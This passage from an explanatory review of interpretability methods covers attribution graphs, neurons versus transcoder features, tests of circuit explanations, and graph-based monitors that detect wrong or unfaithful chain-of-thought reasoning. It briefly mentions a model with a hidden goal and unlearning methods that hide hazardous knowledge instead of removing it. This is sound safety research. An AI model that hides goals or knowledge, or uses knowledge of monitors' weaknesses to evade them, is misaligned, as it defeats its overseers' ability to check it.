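### Scoring every weight in a small model

TWERA estimates a connection's importance from what happens between two features. It does not measure whether the connection changes or improves the model's predictions. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured both effects in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, small enough for them to write out all of its virtual weights. These 331 million weights connected nodes that were input tokens, positions in the text, transcoder features or output tokens.

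Given "ACETYLCHOLIN", the model correctly predicted a final "E". But the largest direct weight from the last input token, "IN", went to the token "utions", which never followed "IN" in the training text. Turner and colleagues scored such weights in two ways.

Effectiveness is the size of a weight's effect on the output, good or bad. For a weight w that leads to an output token, they estimate it as

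effectiveness = ½ × w² × E[s² × p × (1 − p)]

where s is the strength of the source and p is the probability that the model gives the token. With w = 2 and s = 1, the expression inside the average contributes 0.5 to the score if p is 0.5, but only 0.002 if p is 0.001. A weight can therefore be large and have almost no effect because other paths have already ruled out its token. The effectiveness of the weight to "utions" was about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN".

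A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when the weight is removed. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Suppose a weight adds 1 to the logit of a token that has a probability of 0.5. Removing the weight raises the loss by 0.62 if that token comes next and lowers it by 0.38 if another token does. The weight is therefore helpful overall if its token comes next more than 38% of the time. "utions" was never the correct next token, so the weight to it was harmful whenever it had any effect.

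The size of a weight did not reliably show whether it was helpful. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to parts of Chinese characters, which were helpful. But a feature for the ends of words in European languages, especially French, had its largest weights to Arabic script, which were harmful. Ranking by effectiveness moved the Arabic tokens down but left other harmful weights mixed in with the helpful ones. The sampled weights were all helpful only at the very top of the effectiveness range.

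### Reading weights as a wiring diagram

The hope is to remove the interference and read the remaining connections as a wiring diagram of the model. When Turner and colleagues removed the least effective 70% of the virtual weights, the loss rose by only about 0.01, from 3.38. Removing 85% raised it by about 0.07, but that still left about 50 million of the 331 million connections, in a model with just 2.9 million parameters. Cutting the connections to roughly the number of parameters made the model much worse.

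They also estimated the helpfulness of a random sample of 7,765 weights. Almost half (47.6%) helped on average, so a filter that kept only the helpful weights would still leave far too many to read. About 2.4% of the weights accounted for 90% of the help, but that would still be about 8 million connections. The estimate also adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, which may differ from the effect of removing them together.

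Individual weights can mislead even when they do affect the calculation. One feature in the small model became active on line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive weights came from positions in the text, but information about position also reached it through attention, with almost exactly the opposite effect, so the two nearly cancelled. The feature mostly depended on attention to code tokens such as "public", and negative direct weights kept it inactive on other kinds of white space. A diagram showing only the largest positive weights would have left out the attention and the negative weights, and would have suggested that the feature responds to where a token is.

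These results all come from a one-layer model, and computing either score for every connection in a large model is impractical. Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder, for example, has 30 million features, which form hundreds of trillions of pairs. Turner and colleagues found that their effectiveness score ranked weights much like a measure related to TWERA. They doubt that a more refined score would help much and suspect that the main problem is the choice of nodes.

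It is also unclear how much interference matters for safety. Olah and colleagues think researchers can probably ignore it when asking what a model has learned to do, because training does not favour it, but they say this assumption needs serious scrutiny. They also mention a hypothesis that interference is one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model make mistakes.

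### The case for neurons as nodes

Goodfire's researchers argue that the best nodes are the model's own neurons. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later neurons use its output. They grouped these small circuits into "modes", each representing one role the neuron plays. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect, but some had several unrelated roles.

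The researchers also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they tested. Given the description, another model was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages that activated the neuron from random text. The descriptions worked best for strong activations, which also had most of the effect on the model.

Connections are also central to Cammarata's argument against superposition. A well-known circuit in an image model seemed to store a car feature across several dog neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata, who helped find the circuit, now says that no later neuron uses that combination. He thinks most neurons that appear to have unrelated roles developed one role from another in small steps. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

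Shone and Dunlap found that what a neuron adds to the residual stream can be simpler than what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds "John" in both cases, but an automated description based on the activating texts did not mention the name. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers, which should make connections easier to compare across layers. But they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, so a graph of one fact may need many nodes.

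Direct comparisons of neurons with learned features have produced conflicting results. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did substantially better than neurons on all their measures, including how interpretable the units were. However, they kept only neurons above a fixed activation level, and activation strength can be a poor guide to effect. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* selected neurons by their estimated effect on the output and found that these neurons formed circuits as sparse as those made of SAE features. The selection method may therefore explain part of the conflict.

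### Objections to the neuron results

Tigges and colleagues studied a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of many blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When they kept only the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts, the loss rose by 2.9%. inneratom-ai points out that the 7.8% figure leaves out an expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons.

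Some of the apparent tidiness may also come from the router. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens by similarity instead of by the router's choices. The neurons looked almost as selective within these groups as within the router's. This means that much of their selectivity came from sorting the tokens. The test has not yet been run on Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on which token it receives.

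The large number of nodes is a more general problem. With the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss, the largest Gemma 3 model needed about 286,000 neurons per token. Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder had 235 active features per token, but this comparison overstates the transcoder's advantage because its error was much larger.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different concern: neurons may be easy to describe on familiar text and hard to describe on the unusual prompts that matter most for safety, such as jailbreaks, nonsense or patterns the model has to learn within the prompt. The post proposes a simple standard for any explanation, which is that it should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The same concern applies to learned features, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of the scrambled request for password-stealing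 software showed.

### How the choice of nodes changes the relations

Researchers who use neurons as nodes do not need error nodes for the MLPs, because the neurons together produce exactly what each MLP layer adds to the residual stream.

Using neurons instead of learned features is unlikely to remove interference, though. The misleading weight from "IN" to "utions" connected two ordinary tokens rather than learned features. It arose because thousands of tokens share a residual stream with only 256 dimensions. Connections between neurons in different layers also pass through a shared stream.

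Learned features can divide a relation into too many pieces. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew. Anyone asking what makes the model say "during" would find many separate connections, each applying only in some contexts.

Neurons can cause the opposite problem by joining separate relations. In a graph that covers all prompts, the "John" neuron would have connections from both password cracking and the Gospels, although the two need not affect each other. A dictionary with a feature for each would show two separate paths to "John". Grouping a neuron's connections into modes, as Tigges and colleagues do, could separate them again, but then the nodes would no longer be just neurons.

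Neurons have a practical advantage for studying what further training has changed, because both versions of a model have the same neurons. Shone and Dunlap compared them one by one to find neurons responsible for trained-in behaviours. Lindsey and colleagues, by contrast, had to train a new transcoder before they could study the version of Haiku with a hidden goal. Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appeared to hide it instead of removing it.

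## Testing whether a relational explanation is true

Anyone who publishes an attribution graph makes at least four claims about the model. For the Dallas prompt, they would claim that a certain feature represents Texas, that it affects the answer, that it does so by activating the "say Austin" features, and that nothing missing from the graph would change this account. Each claim needs its own test. For example, removing the Texas feature might change the answer even if the feature's label is wrong or it affects the answer through a different path.

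### Checking the labels

A label implies a prediction about what will happen when the feature changes. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, test such predictions by swapping activations between prompts. Suppose a researcher thinks that certain features record whether to carry a one in addition. While the model adds 17 and 25, which requires a carry, the researcher replaces those features' values with the values from 30 + 47, which does not. If the label is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is

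interchange intervention accuracy = swaps that produce the predicted answer ÷ all swaps

In Llama-3.1 8B, a method that learns directions from labelled examples scored 65% for the carry at its best layer and 99% for the letter of the correct option in easy science questions. SAE features generally did no better than the raw activation values. The score also depends on which prompts the researcher pairs, because a badly chosen set of pairs may never distinguish the proposed label from a rival one.

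In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, a later version of the 2025 probe-prompting study, Birardi and Paulo (2026) applied a similar test to groups of features in Gemma-2 2B. They measured each feature's activation on four or five extra prompts, labelled it by what consistently activated it, and grouped features with the same label. They then suppressed the groups for one example (such as a state, its capital and one of its cities) and amplified the groups for another. If the labels are right, the model should name the second state's capital.

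Strong steering can disrupt a model in many ways, so the researchers compared the labelled groups with two controls. One used random features from outside the labelled groups, with the same number at each layer as the labelled groups had. The other used the most influential features in the graph, regardless of label, adding them until their total influence matched that of the labelled groups. The table gives the share of swaps that produced the intended answer.

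| Question | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

A success in these figures means that at least one of several combinations of groups and steering strengths worked, so a single attempt would succeed less often. But the controls also had several attempts, and the large gaps for capitals and authors are good evidence that the labels carry information about the features' effects.

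In three of the four domains, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did. So if a model stops giving the right answer after an intervention, that is only weak evidence that the label was right. An intervention is much less likely to steer the model to a particular new answer by accident.

### Checking that the nodes matter

Researchers can remove a set of nodes to see whether the behaviour fails, which tests whether the nodes are necessary. Or they can remove everything else to see whether the behaviour survives, which tests whether the nodes are sufficient. Mueller and colleagues score the second test as

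faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) ÷ (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one, and "nothing" means that every component's value is replaced. If m is 4 for the full model, 1 for nothing and 3.4 for the circuit, faithfulness is 2.4 ÷ 3 = 0.8. Despite its name, faithfulness compares only outputs.

Necessity tests often make important parts look unimportant, because other parts can do the same job. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are one example. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found a similar pattern for features on the same indirect-object task. Each feature responded mainly when one particular name was the right answer. Removing one lowered that name's lead by an average of 0.67 logits and had almost no effect on prompts with other answers. But with 15 of these features removed at once, the model still answered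 98% of prompts correctly, and the correct name's average lead fell only from 3.71 to 3.33 logits.

Such resilience may occur because other parts carried the same information all along, or because they became active only after the removal. To distinguish these, a researcher can repeat the ablation while holding the other parts at their original values. If the damage is much greater, the other parts were compensating. In Munigety's experiment, the 15 features accounted for only 31% of the variance in the activation, so plenty of information remained for later layers to use.

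The study also gives a reason to test nodes on reworded prompts. When Munigety changed the sentence structure, the features were only 10–20% less active, but the effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. The main attention heads kept nearly all of their effect. A feature can still match its label on new prompts after losing much of its influence.

Highly selective features were not the most influential either. Among ten features, the correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56. With so few features, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so the result doesn't establish that selective features matter less, but it is a reason not to rank features by selectivity alone.

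The result can also depend on how a feature is removed. Setting a feature to zero, or to −10 times its normal strength, may put the model in a state it never reaches on real text. Patching in a value from another prompt uses one the component actually takes, but the combination of patched and unpatched values may still be unusual. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with ones from other prompts.

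### Blocking a single edge

Removing a feature tests all its outgoing edges at once. To test one edge, a researcher subtracts the source's contribution from the target's input and leaves the source's other effects intact.

In the invented Dallas graph from earlier, removing the Texas feature lowers the "Austin" logit from 5 to 2.5. Blocking only the edge from Texas to "say Austin" lowers the strength of "say Austin" from 4 to 2 and the logit from 5 to 3.5. This edge therefore accounts for 1.5 of the 2.5 that Texas contributes to the logit.

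Tests of direct edges between features are almost certain to succeed when attention is frozen, because the effect of one feature on the next then depends on the same fixed weights that define the edge. Ameisen and colleagues describe these edges as "nearly forced" to pass. Testing effects further along the chain is more informative. If A activates B and B activates C, suppressing A should also weaken C and change the output as predicted.

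Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts in turn and measured how the features downstream changed. The changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graphs. Influence also predicted a feature's effect on the output better than the feature's activation strength or its direct edge to the output did. The graphs therefore rank effects reasonably well, though a rank correlation does not show whether the predicted sizes are right.

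The researchers also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the two models had changed in similar directions (cosine about 0.8), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew substantially over the following layers, so a long chain of steps in a graph needs more evidence than a single step.

Their tests of individual cases were less strict. They usually changed whole groups of features, checked only the direction of the effect and reported the range of layers where the effect was largest.

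### Removing two features separately and together

A two-by-two ablation measures the interaction between two features, as defined earlier, from the output in four conditions:

both kept − first removed − second removed + both removed

The table applies this to the invented Dallas graph. In the last row, "say Austin" has a threshold of 3, as in the earlier example.

| Pair of features | Both kept | Texas removed | Other removed | Both removed | Interaction |
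|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and "say Austin" | 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Texas and "say a capital", no threshold | 5 | 2.5 | 3.275 | 0.775 | 0 |
| Texas and "say a capital", threshold of 3 | 5 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 3 |

The first row tests the edge from Texas to "say Austin". Removing Texas lowers the output by 2.5 when "say Austin" is present but by only 1 when it is absent. The difference, 1.5, is the part of Texas's influence that depends on "say Austin", and blocking the edge lowers the output by the same amount. If Texas worked only through "say Austin", removing Texas would have no effect when "say Austin" was absent.

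The Texas and "say a capital" features do not feed into each other, so their interaction shows whether a later feature requires both. Their effects add up without the threshold, but with it the interaction is 3. The two-by-two ablation therefore detects a difference that the graph's edges cannot show.

A negative interaction suggests that one feature can stand in for the other. If the logit stayed at 5 when either feature alone was missing but fell to 1 when both were, the interaction would be 5 − 5 − 5 + 1 = −4.

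Counting correct answers can create an interaction by itself, as in the steering experiments discussed earlier, so it is better to measure logits too and to average each condition over many prompts.

Testing every combination is impossible for most graphs. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka attribution* that a complete causal account of n components requires 2ⁿ interventions, or about 36 quadrillion for the pruned 55-node graph mentioned earlier. Researchers can instead use SAR to estimate the overall amount of interaction, and run two-by-two ablations only on the pairs that matter most to the explanation.

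### How much the graph covers

Two scores, both based on the influence measure described earlier, show how much of a graph depends on error nodes:

replacement score = influence of prompt tokens ÷ influence of prompt tokens and error nodes

completeness score = Σ(influence of node × share of its input that does not come from error nodes) ÷ Σ(influence of node)

The sums in the completeness score cover every node that receives input, and the output itself counts with a weight of 1.

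In the invented Dallas graph, Texas has an influence of 0.5 and gets 20% of its input from an error node, so the error node's influence is 0.1. If "Dallas" and "capital" stand for the prompt's tokens, they account for the remaining influence, and the replacement score is 0.9. The completeness score is higher, about 0.96, because it counts each well-explained step, not just complete paths back to the prompt, and only one of the four nodes that receive input gets any of it from an error node.

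Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for their cross-layer transcoders. For one prompt in Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model, the replacement score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders, and the completeness scores were 0.80 and 0.78.

These figures describe graphs before pruning. When Ameisen and colleagues counted pruned nodes as errors, the completeness score for the earlier acronym prompt fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.58 with 27. The simplified diagrams in their paper contain even less, and often leave out dull but necessary features, such as one that recognises a maths problem. They chose not to score these diagrams.

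Both scores describe the replacement model, so a high score does not show that the original model works the same way. A transcoder can even score higher by skipping a step. In the second version of the invented graph, Texas has no influence, so neither does the error node that feeds it, and both scores rise to 1. If the original model does use Texas, the wrong graph scores higher than the right one.

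Comparing outputs would not reveal the mistake. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that two mechanisms with the same outputs in every test count as equally faithful, even if the readable parts of one correspond to nothing in the other. Intervening on features provides better evidence because researchers measure the effects in the original model, but the features still come from the transcoder.

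Higher coverage may also add little to a particular explanation. For the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2 2B, people had labelled a 21-feature subgraph that had a replacement score of 0.30 and a completeness score of 0.70. Birardi and Paulo's automatic method produced a 458-feature subgraph with scores of 0.53 and 0.83. They used each set of labels to steer the model's answers for 49 other states towards Austin. This worked for 40 states with the automatic labels and 38 with the human labels.

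### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "brain activity" that seemed to predict the people's emotions. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests, so some gave positive results by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has similar problems. It cites studies in which SAEs, circuit searches and other methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The plausibility of an explanation is therefore only weak evidence that it is true.

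The paper's remedy is to run the same method on randomised versions of the network and compare the scores:

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of randomised networks)

If three of 100 randomised networks match or beat the real one, p is 4 ÷ 101, or about 0.04. With 20 randomised networks, the lowest possible p is 1 ÷ 21, or about 0.048, so even a small number of networks can be useful.

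In one demonstration, simple classifiers predicted the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT, an older language model, and did much better than guessing at every layer. But classifiers trained on 100 randomised copies of BERT also did well, and no layer of the real model gave significantly better results than the copies. A sentence's words already contain information about sentiment, and some of it remains after random processing.

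The paper calls this test a low bar. Passing it shows that the method can detect something training produced, but doesn't show that the explanation is correct. For attribution graphs, the test could also take a lot of compute, because a full version would require training a new transcoder for each randomised network. Comparing the chosen features with matched-random ones, as in the probe-prompting study, takes less compute, but tests only whether the chosen features have a special effect within the trained model.

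The paper also recommends reporting how much an explanation changes with different prompts, random seeds and analysis choices. If several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report all of them.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

The paper illustrates this ambiguity with a tiny network. Two parts, A and B, each copy the same input, which is 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either copy is 1. A circuit containing only A, only B, or both always gives the right output, so all three have perfect faithfulness. Preferring the smallest circuit does not resolve the ambiguity, because the circuits with only A and only B are the same size.

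Interventions can show which circuit is correct. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, which the circuit with only B fails to predict. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both parts predicts every result. In a large network, it is hard to know which interventions would distinguish the candidate circuits.

More than one explanation can fit even when researchers can check every possibility. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined small networks that compute XOR. One network contained 59 candidate circuits, and four of 56 possible logical formulas matched its internal activity. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) presents a proof that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour, because different sets of edges can add up to nearly the same result.

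Trained language models also provide evidence. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternative groups were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work on Llama-2 7B in which several interchangeable pathways wrote the answer at the same time. However, some variation comes from the search itself. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing the example prompts with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit.

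If a model uses two pathways to produce a behaviour, an explanation that describes only one is incomplete but not false. The omission could still be serious, because a developer who disabled one pathway to a dangerous behaviour might wrongly conclude that the model could no longer produce it.

### Benchmarks and planted circuits

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares methods for finding circuits in four open models. Each method ranks a model's edges, and the benchmark measures faithfulness for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. Its circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average gap between faithfulness and 1, so lower is better.

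Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to use a known circuit for the indirect-object task, so they could check the ranking directly. They measured the probability that a real edge ranks above a false one. Guessing would give 0.5 on average. The table shows some of their results.

| Method | CMD, indirect objects, GPT-2 | CMD, indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 | CMD, multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Real edge ranked higher, planted circuit |
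|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Measured effect of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Effect estimated from one gradient | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Effect estimated from gradients averaged over several activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

Measuring each edge's effect exactly produced the best circuits in GPT-2 but did worse than random ranking on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. The method is slow, so they used fewer examples, and the effects of removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. Even the best method would rank a false edge above a real one about a fifth of the time.

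*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the same benchmark. Teams improved some results by combining several methods' rankings and by discarding edges whose effects changed sign between samples. Another entry removed one complete path at a time, whereas ordinary path patching can affect several paths that share edges. This entry had a CMD of 0.02 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 but a worse 0.57 in Qwen-2.5. The competition results do not include scores for the new methods on the planted circuit.

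A high place on the leaderboard can also be misleading. Arora and colleagues' method scored 5.6 on the benchmark's other measure, the circuit performance ratio, and the runner-up scored 1.95. This ratio averages faithfulness itself, so a circuit can score above 1 by favouring the right answer more strongly than the full model does. The ratio is useful for finding components that help with a task, but a circuit that favours the right answer several times too strongly does not describe the model accurately. Arora and colleagues recognise the problem and add a measure of how often small circuits choose the right answer.

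These benchmarks mostly cover attention heads and MLP layers in short tasks. For cross-layer transcoders, the closest test with a known answer is the toy model described earlier, in which the transcoder replaced a chain of steps with direct paths. Researchers have not yet shown that attribution graphs can reliably recover a planted mechanism as complex as a refusal or a hidden goal.

### How to check a published graph

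A reader can carry out the first three steps from the paper alone. The others require access to the model and its transcoder.

1. Write the explanation as a short chain, such as "Dallas activates Texas, which activates 'say Austin'", and note a result that would contradict it.
2. Find the replacement and completeness scores of the pruned graph, and check whether error nodes feed any feature in the chain.
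3. Check whether the researchers tested the original model, measured effects beyond the next feature and used matched-random controls. If not, treat the graph as a hypothesis.
4. Test the labels on new and reworded prompts. Then swap in features from another prompt and see whether the model gives the specific answer that the labels predict.
5. Remove the main features using values from other prompts, and compare the effect with that of random features from the same layers. Repeat with the other components held fixed to detect compensation.
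6. Block the most important edge and measure the output, first with attention frozen and then with it free to change. Run a two-by-two ablation on any pair that the explanation describes as working together.
7. Repeat the analysis with equivalent prompts and a different transcoder. Keep the parts of the chain that survive, and list any other explanation that passes the same tests.

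## Predicting reasoning errors from attribution graphs

Attribution graphs can help with monitoring only if they reveal something about a reply that nobody has worked out by hand. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (posted October 2025, revised February 2026) tested whether the graph for one step of a model's written reasoning can predict that the step is wrong. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), predicted errors better than every simpler method they compared it with. However, their experiments don't establish that the connections in the graphs were responsible for this improvement, and CRV raises too many false alarms for routine use.

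### How CRV scores a step

Zhao and colleagues trained a transcoder for each MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, at most 128 of which are active on any token. The model wrote out solutions to three kinds of problem: Boolean expressions such as "(True or False) and True", arithmetic with single-digit numbers, and school maths word problems from the GSM8K dataset.

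For each step, CRV builds an attribution graph at the step's last token, prunes it and reduces it to a fixed set of statistics, in three families:

- Global statistics include the number of active features and how confident the model is about the next token.
- Node statistics include the average, maximum and spread of the features' strengths, their influence on the output, and the number of active features in each layer.
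- Topological statistics include how densely the nodes are connected, whether some of them act as hubs, and how short the shortest path is from the prompt to the output.

A gradient-boosted classifier, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, then learns which values of the graph statistics go with errors. Its input doesn't identify the features, so it could not distinguish a step that used a multiplication feature from one that used an addition feature in the same layer if their statistics matched. CRV therefore uses a numerical summary of the graph rather than a feature list or a full relational explanation.

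The classifier also needs steps labelled as correct or incorrect. For Boolean and arithmetic problems, the researchers kept a step only if a larger language model and an automatic check agreed on its label. For GSM8K, they relied on the larger model alone. They discarded everything after the first error in a solution, because a later step can calculate correctly from a wrong number.

### Strong results within a task, weak transfer between tasks

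The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%. The table shows how the results on each task depend on which task supplied the training examples.

| Tested on | Best simpler method | CRV trained on Boolean | CRV trained on arithmetic | CRV trained on GSM8K | CRV trained on all three |
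|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 58.81 | 75.87 | 61.58 | 45.77 | 65.18 |
| Arithmetic | 76.45 | 69.59 | 92.47 | 55.11 | 90.51 |
| GSM8K | 62.55 | 44.37 | 57.04 | 70.17 | 70.62 |

When CRV was trained and tested on the same task, it beat the best simpler method by about 17 points on Boolean expressions, 16 on arithmetic and 8 on GSM8K. These methods used only the model's output probabilities or logits and needed no training. CRV's advantage on arithmetic held as the expressions got longer.

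CRV transferred poorly to new tasks. When it was trained on one task and tested on another, it beat the best simpler method in only one of six combinations. The classifier trained on arithmetic did badly even on GSM8K, whose problems also involve arithmetic. A single classifier could learn several kinds of error, but only if its training data included examples of each.

Zhao and colleagues also built the graph at the end of the previous step, before the model had written the step in question. This lowered the AUROC for arithmetic to 85.95 but made almost no difference on GSM8K (70.32). So on word problems, CRV may partly detect that a difficult step is coming up, rather than that the model has made a mistake in it.

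### Whether the connections do the work

The topological statistics, which describe how nodes connect, were the least important to the classifier on arithmetic. The researchers removed one family of statistics at a time and retrained the classifier. AUROC fell from 92.47 to 90.89 without the topological statistics, to 89.62 without the global statistics, and to 88.31 without the node statistics.

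This doesn't mean that connections contribute almost nothing. The node statistics include influence scores, which CRV calculates from the edges, so some relational information remains when the topological statistics are removed. The families also overlap, so the classifier may be able to make up for a missing one from the other two.

A cleaner test would give a classifier only the active features and their strengths. The paper's appendices compare several types of classifier, two versions of the transcoders and two token positions, but all of these comparisons use the graph statistics. CRV's advantage could come from the edges, the transcoder features themselves, or just the number of active features.

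The comparison with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations, is also less informative than it seems. Zhao and colleagues' probes scored only 53 to 56. On Boolean expressions and GSM8K, the best probes used the token embeddings, which the model has not yet processed. This suggests the probes found very little, perhaps because the researchers averaged the activations over the whole step. Using the last token alone did slightly worse.

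Probes can do much better on a narrower problem. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, studied three-digit addition in Gemma 2 2B. They read the activations at the equals sign, just before the model wrote its answer. One detector used two probes, one to predict the first digit the model would write and one to predict the correct digit, and it predicted an error when they disagreed. Most of their detectors were over 90% accurate. Without retraining, they were about 85% accurate on addition steps in GSM8K problems.

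These results are not directly comparable with CRV's, because about half of the examples were errors and every step was an addition in a fixed format. CRV also had to catch other mistakes, such as doing operations in the wrong order. The results still suggest that a better-designed probe could have narrowed the gap. They also show that a detector can use a relation without tracing a graph, since neither digit alone indicates an error and the detector has to compare the two.

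### Repairing two errors

Zhao and colleagues used CRV to correct a mistake in 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). The model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 7 by 14, when it should have added 7 first. CRV flagged the step, and the researchers found a highly active multiplication feature in the last layer. When they set this feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147.

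In another case, the model had to evaluate −(5 + (4 × 9)). It subtracted 41 from −1 and answered −42. Amplifying a multiplication feature made it multiply 41 by −1 instead, which gave the correct answer, −41.

These two repairs are evidence that the features can affect the errors, but the examples were selected, and random features were not tested as controls. In each case the researchers changed one feature, chosen for its meaning, so a list of active features with good labels might have led to the same repair.

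### Why most alarms would be false

Errors were rare in the test data: 0.2% of Boolean steps, 1.2% of arithmetic steps and 6.6% of GSM8K steps. If r is the share of steps that are wrong, the share of alarms that are real is

(r × recall) ÷ (r × recall + (1 − r) × false-positive rate)

Recall is the share of wrong steps that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of correct steps that it flags. The next table applies CRV's results to 100,000 steps, with the threshold set to flag 95% of wrong steps.

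| | Wrong steps | Errors caught | False-positive rate | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 200 | 190 | 79.17% | about 79,000 | 0.24% |
| Arithmetic | 1,200 | 1,140 | 37.09% | about 36,600 | 3.0% |
| GSM8K | 6,600 | 6,270 | 79.61% | about 74,400 | 7.8% |

Someone checking the Boolean alarms would find one error in about 417 steps, compared with one in 500 when checking steps at random, so CRV would save very little work.

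A stricter threshold would miss more errors but raise fewer false alarms. Averaged over the possible thresholds, the share of alarms that flagged actual errors was 28.92% for arithmetic and 14.3% for GSM8K, but still only 0.97% for Boolean expressions. CRV could therefore help choose arithmetic steps for review if missing many errors is acceptable.

The error rates are low partly because of how the steps were labelled. Judging by its accuracy at each difficulty level, the model got roughly 3,900 Boolean expressions wrong, but the dataset contains only about 250 wrong steps. Requiring both checks to agree probably removed many of the others. The errors that remain may be unusually clear-cut, in which case CRV would do worse on the errors that were left out. Even with an error rate of 3%, about 96% of the alarms would be false at the same threshold.

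CRV also takes orders of magnitude more computation than the simpler methods, because it needs a full set of transcoders and a new graph for every step. Zhao and colleagues present it as a research instrument, not a practical monitor.

### Other detectors that use graphs

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied unfaithful reasoning rather than wrong reasoning in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*. Their method, CIE-Scorer, builds a small attribution graph for each sentence, using only a few informative tokens. A neural network condenses these graphs, and the method measures how far the result differs from the model's internal representation of the written sentences. It treats a large difference as a sign of unfaithfulness.

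On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, CIE-Scorer was 78% accurate, CRV was 68% accurate, and a language model that judged the text alone was 61.1% accurate. On algebra problems, CIE-Scorer was 77% accurate, but CRV did worse than the text-only judge, with 63% accuracy compared with 73.7%. CRV ran out of memory on the other two datasets.

Removing the network that condenses the graphs lowered CIE-Scorer's accuracy on TruthfulQA to 67%. But Shen and colleagues did not test a version that received only the active features, and the edges they removed in another test connected sentences rather than features. The labels are also a problem, because human annotators assigned them based on visible signs, such as reasoning that seems to justify an answer chosen in advance. The detector may therefore have learned what looks unfaithful to people, which may not match what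 the model computed.

*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a graph's structure is informative in itself. The researchers studied Llama 3 8B answering questions using retrieved documents. Their graphs combined all the features at a token into one node, so the error detector received each token's role and connections but not what the features represented. Graphs for correct answers tended to have longer paths and influence spread over more nodes. The detector improved accuracy by 11.53% on average over asking the model whether its own answer was right. Guo and colleagues did not compare it with a probe or a feature list, so a simpler method might have done as well.

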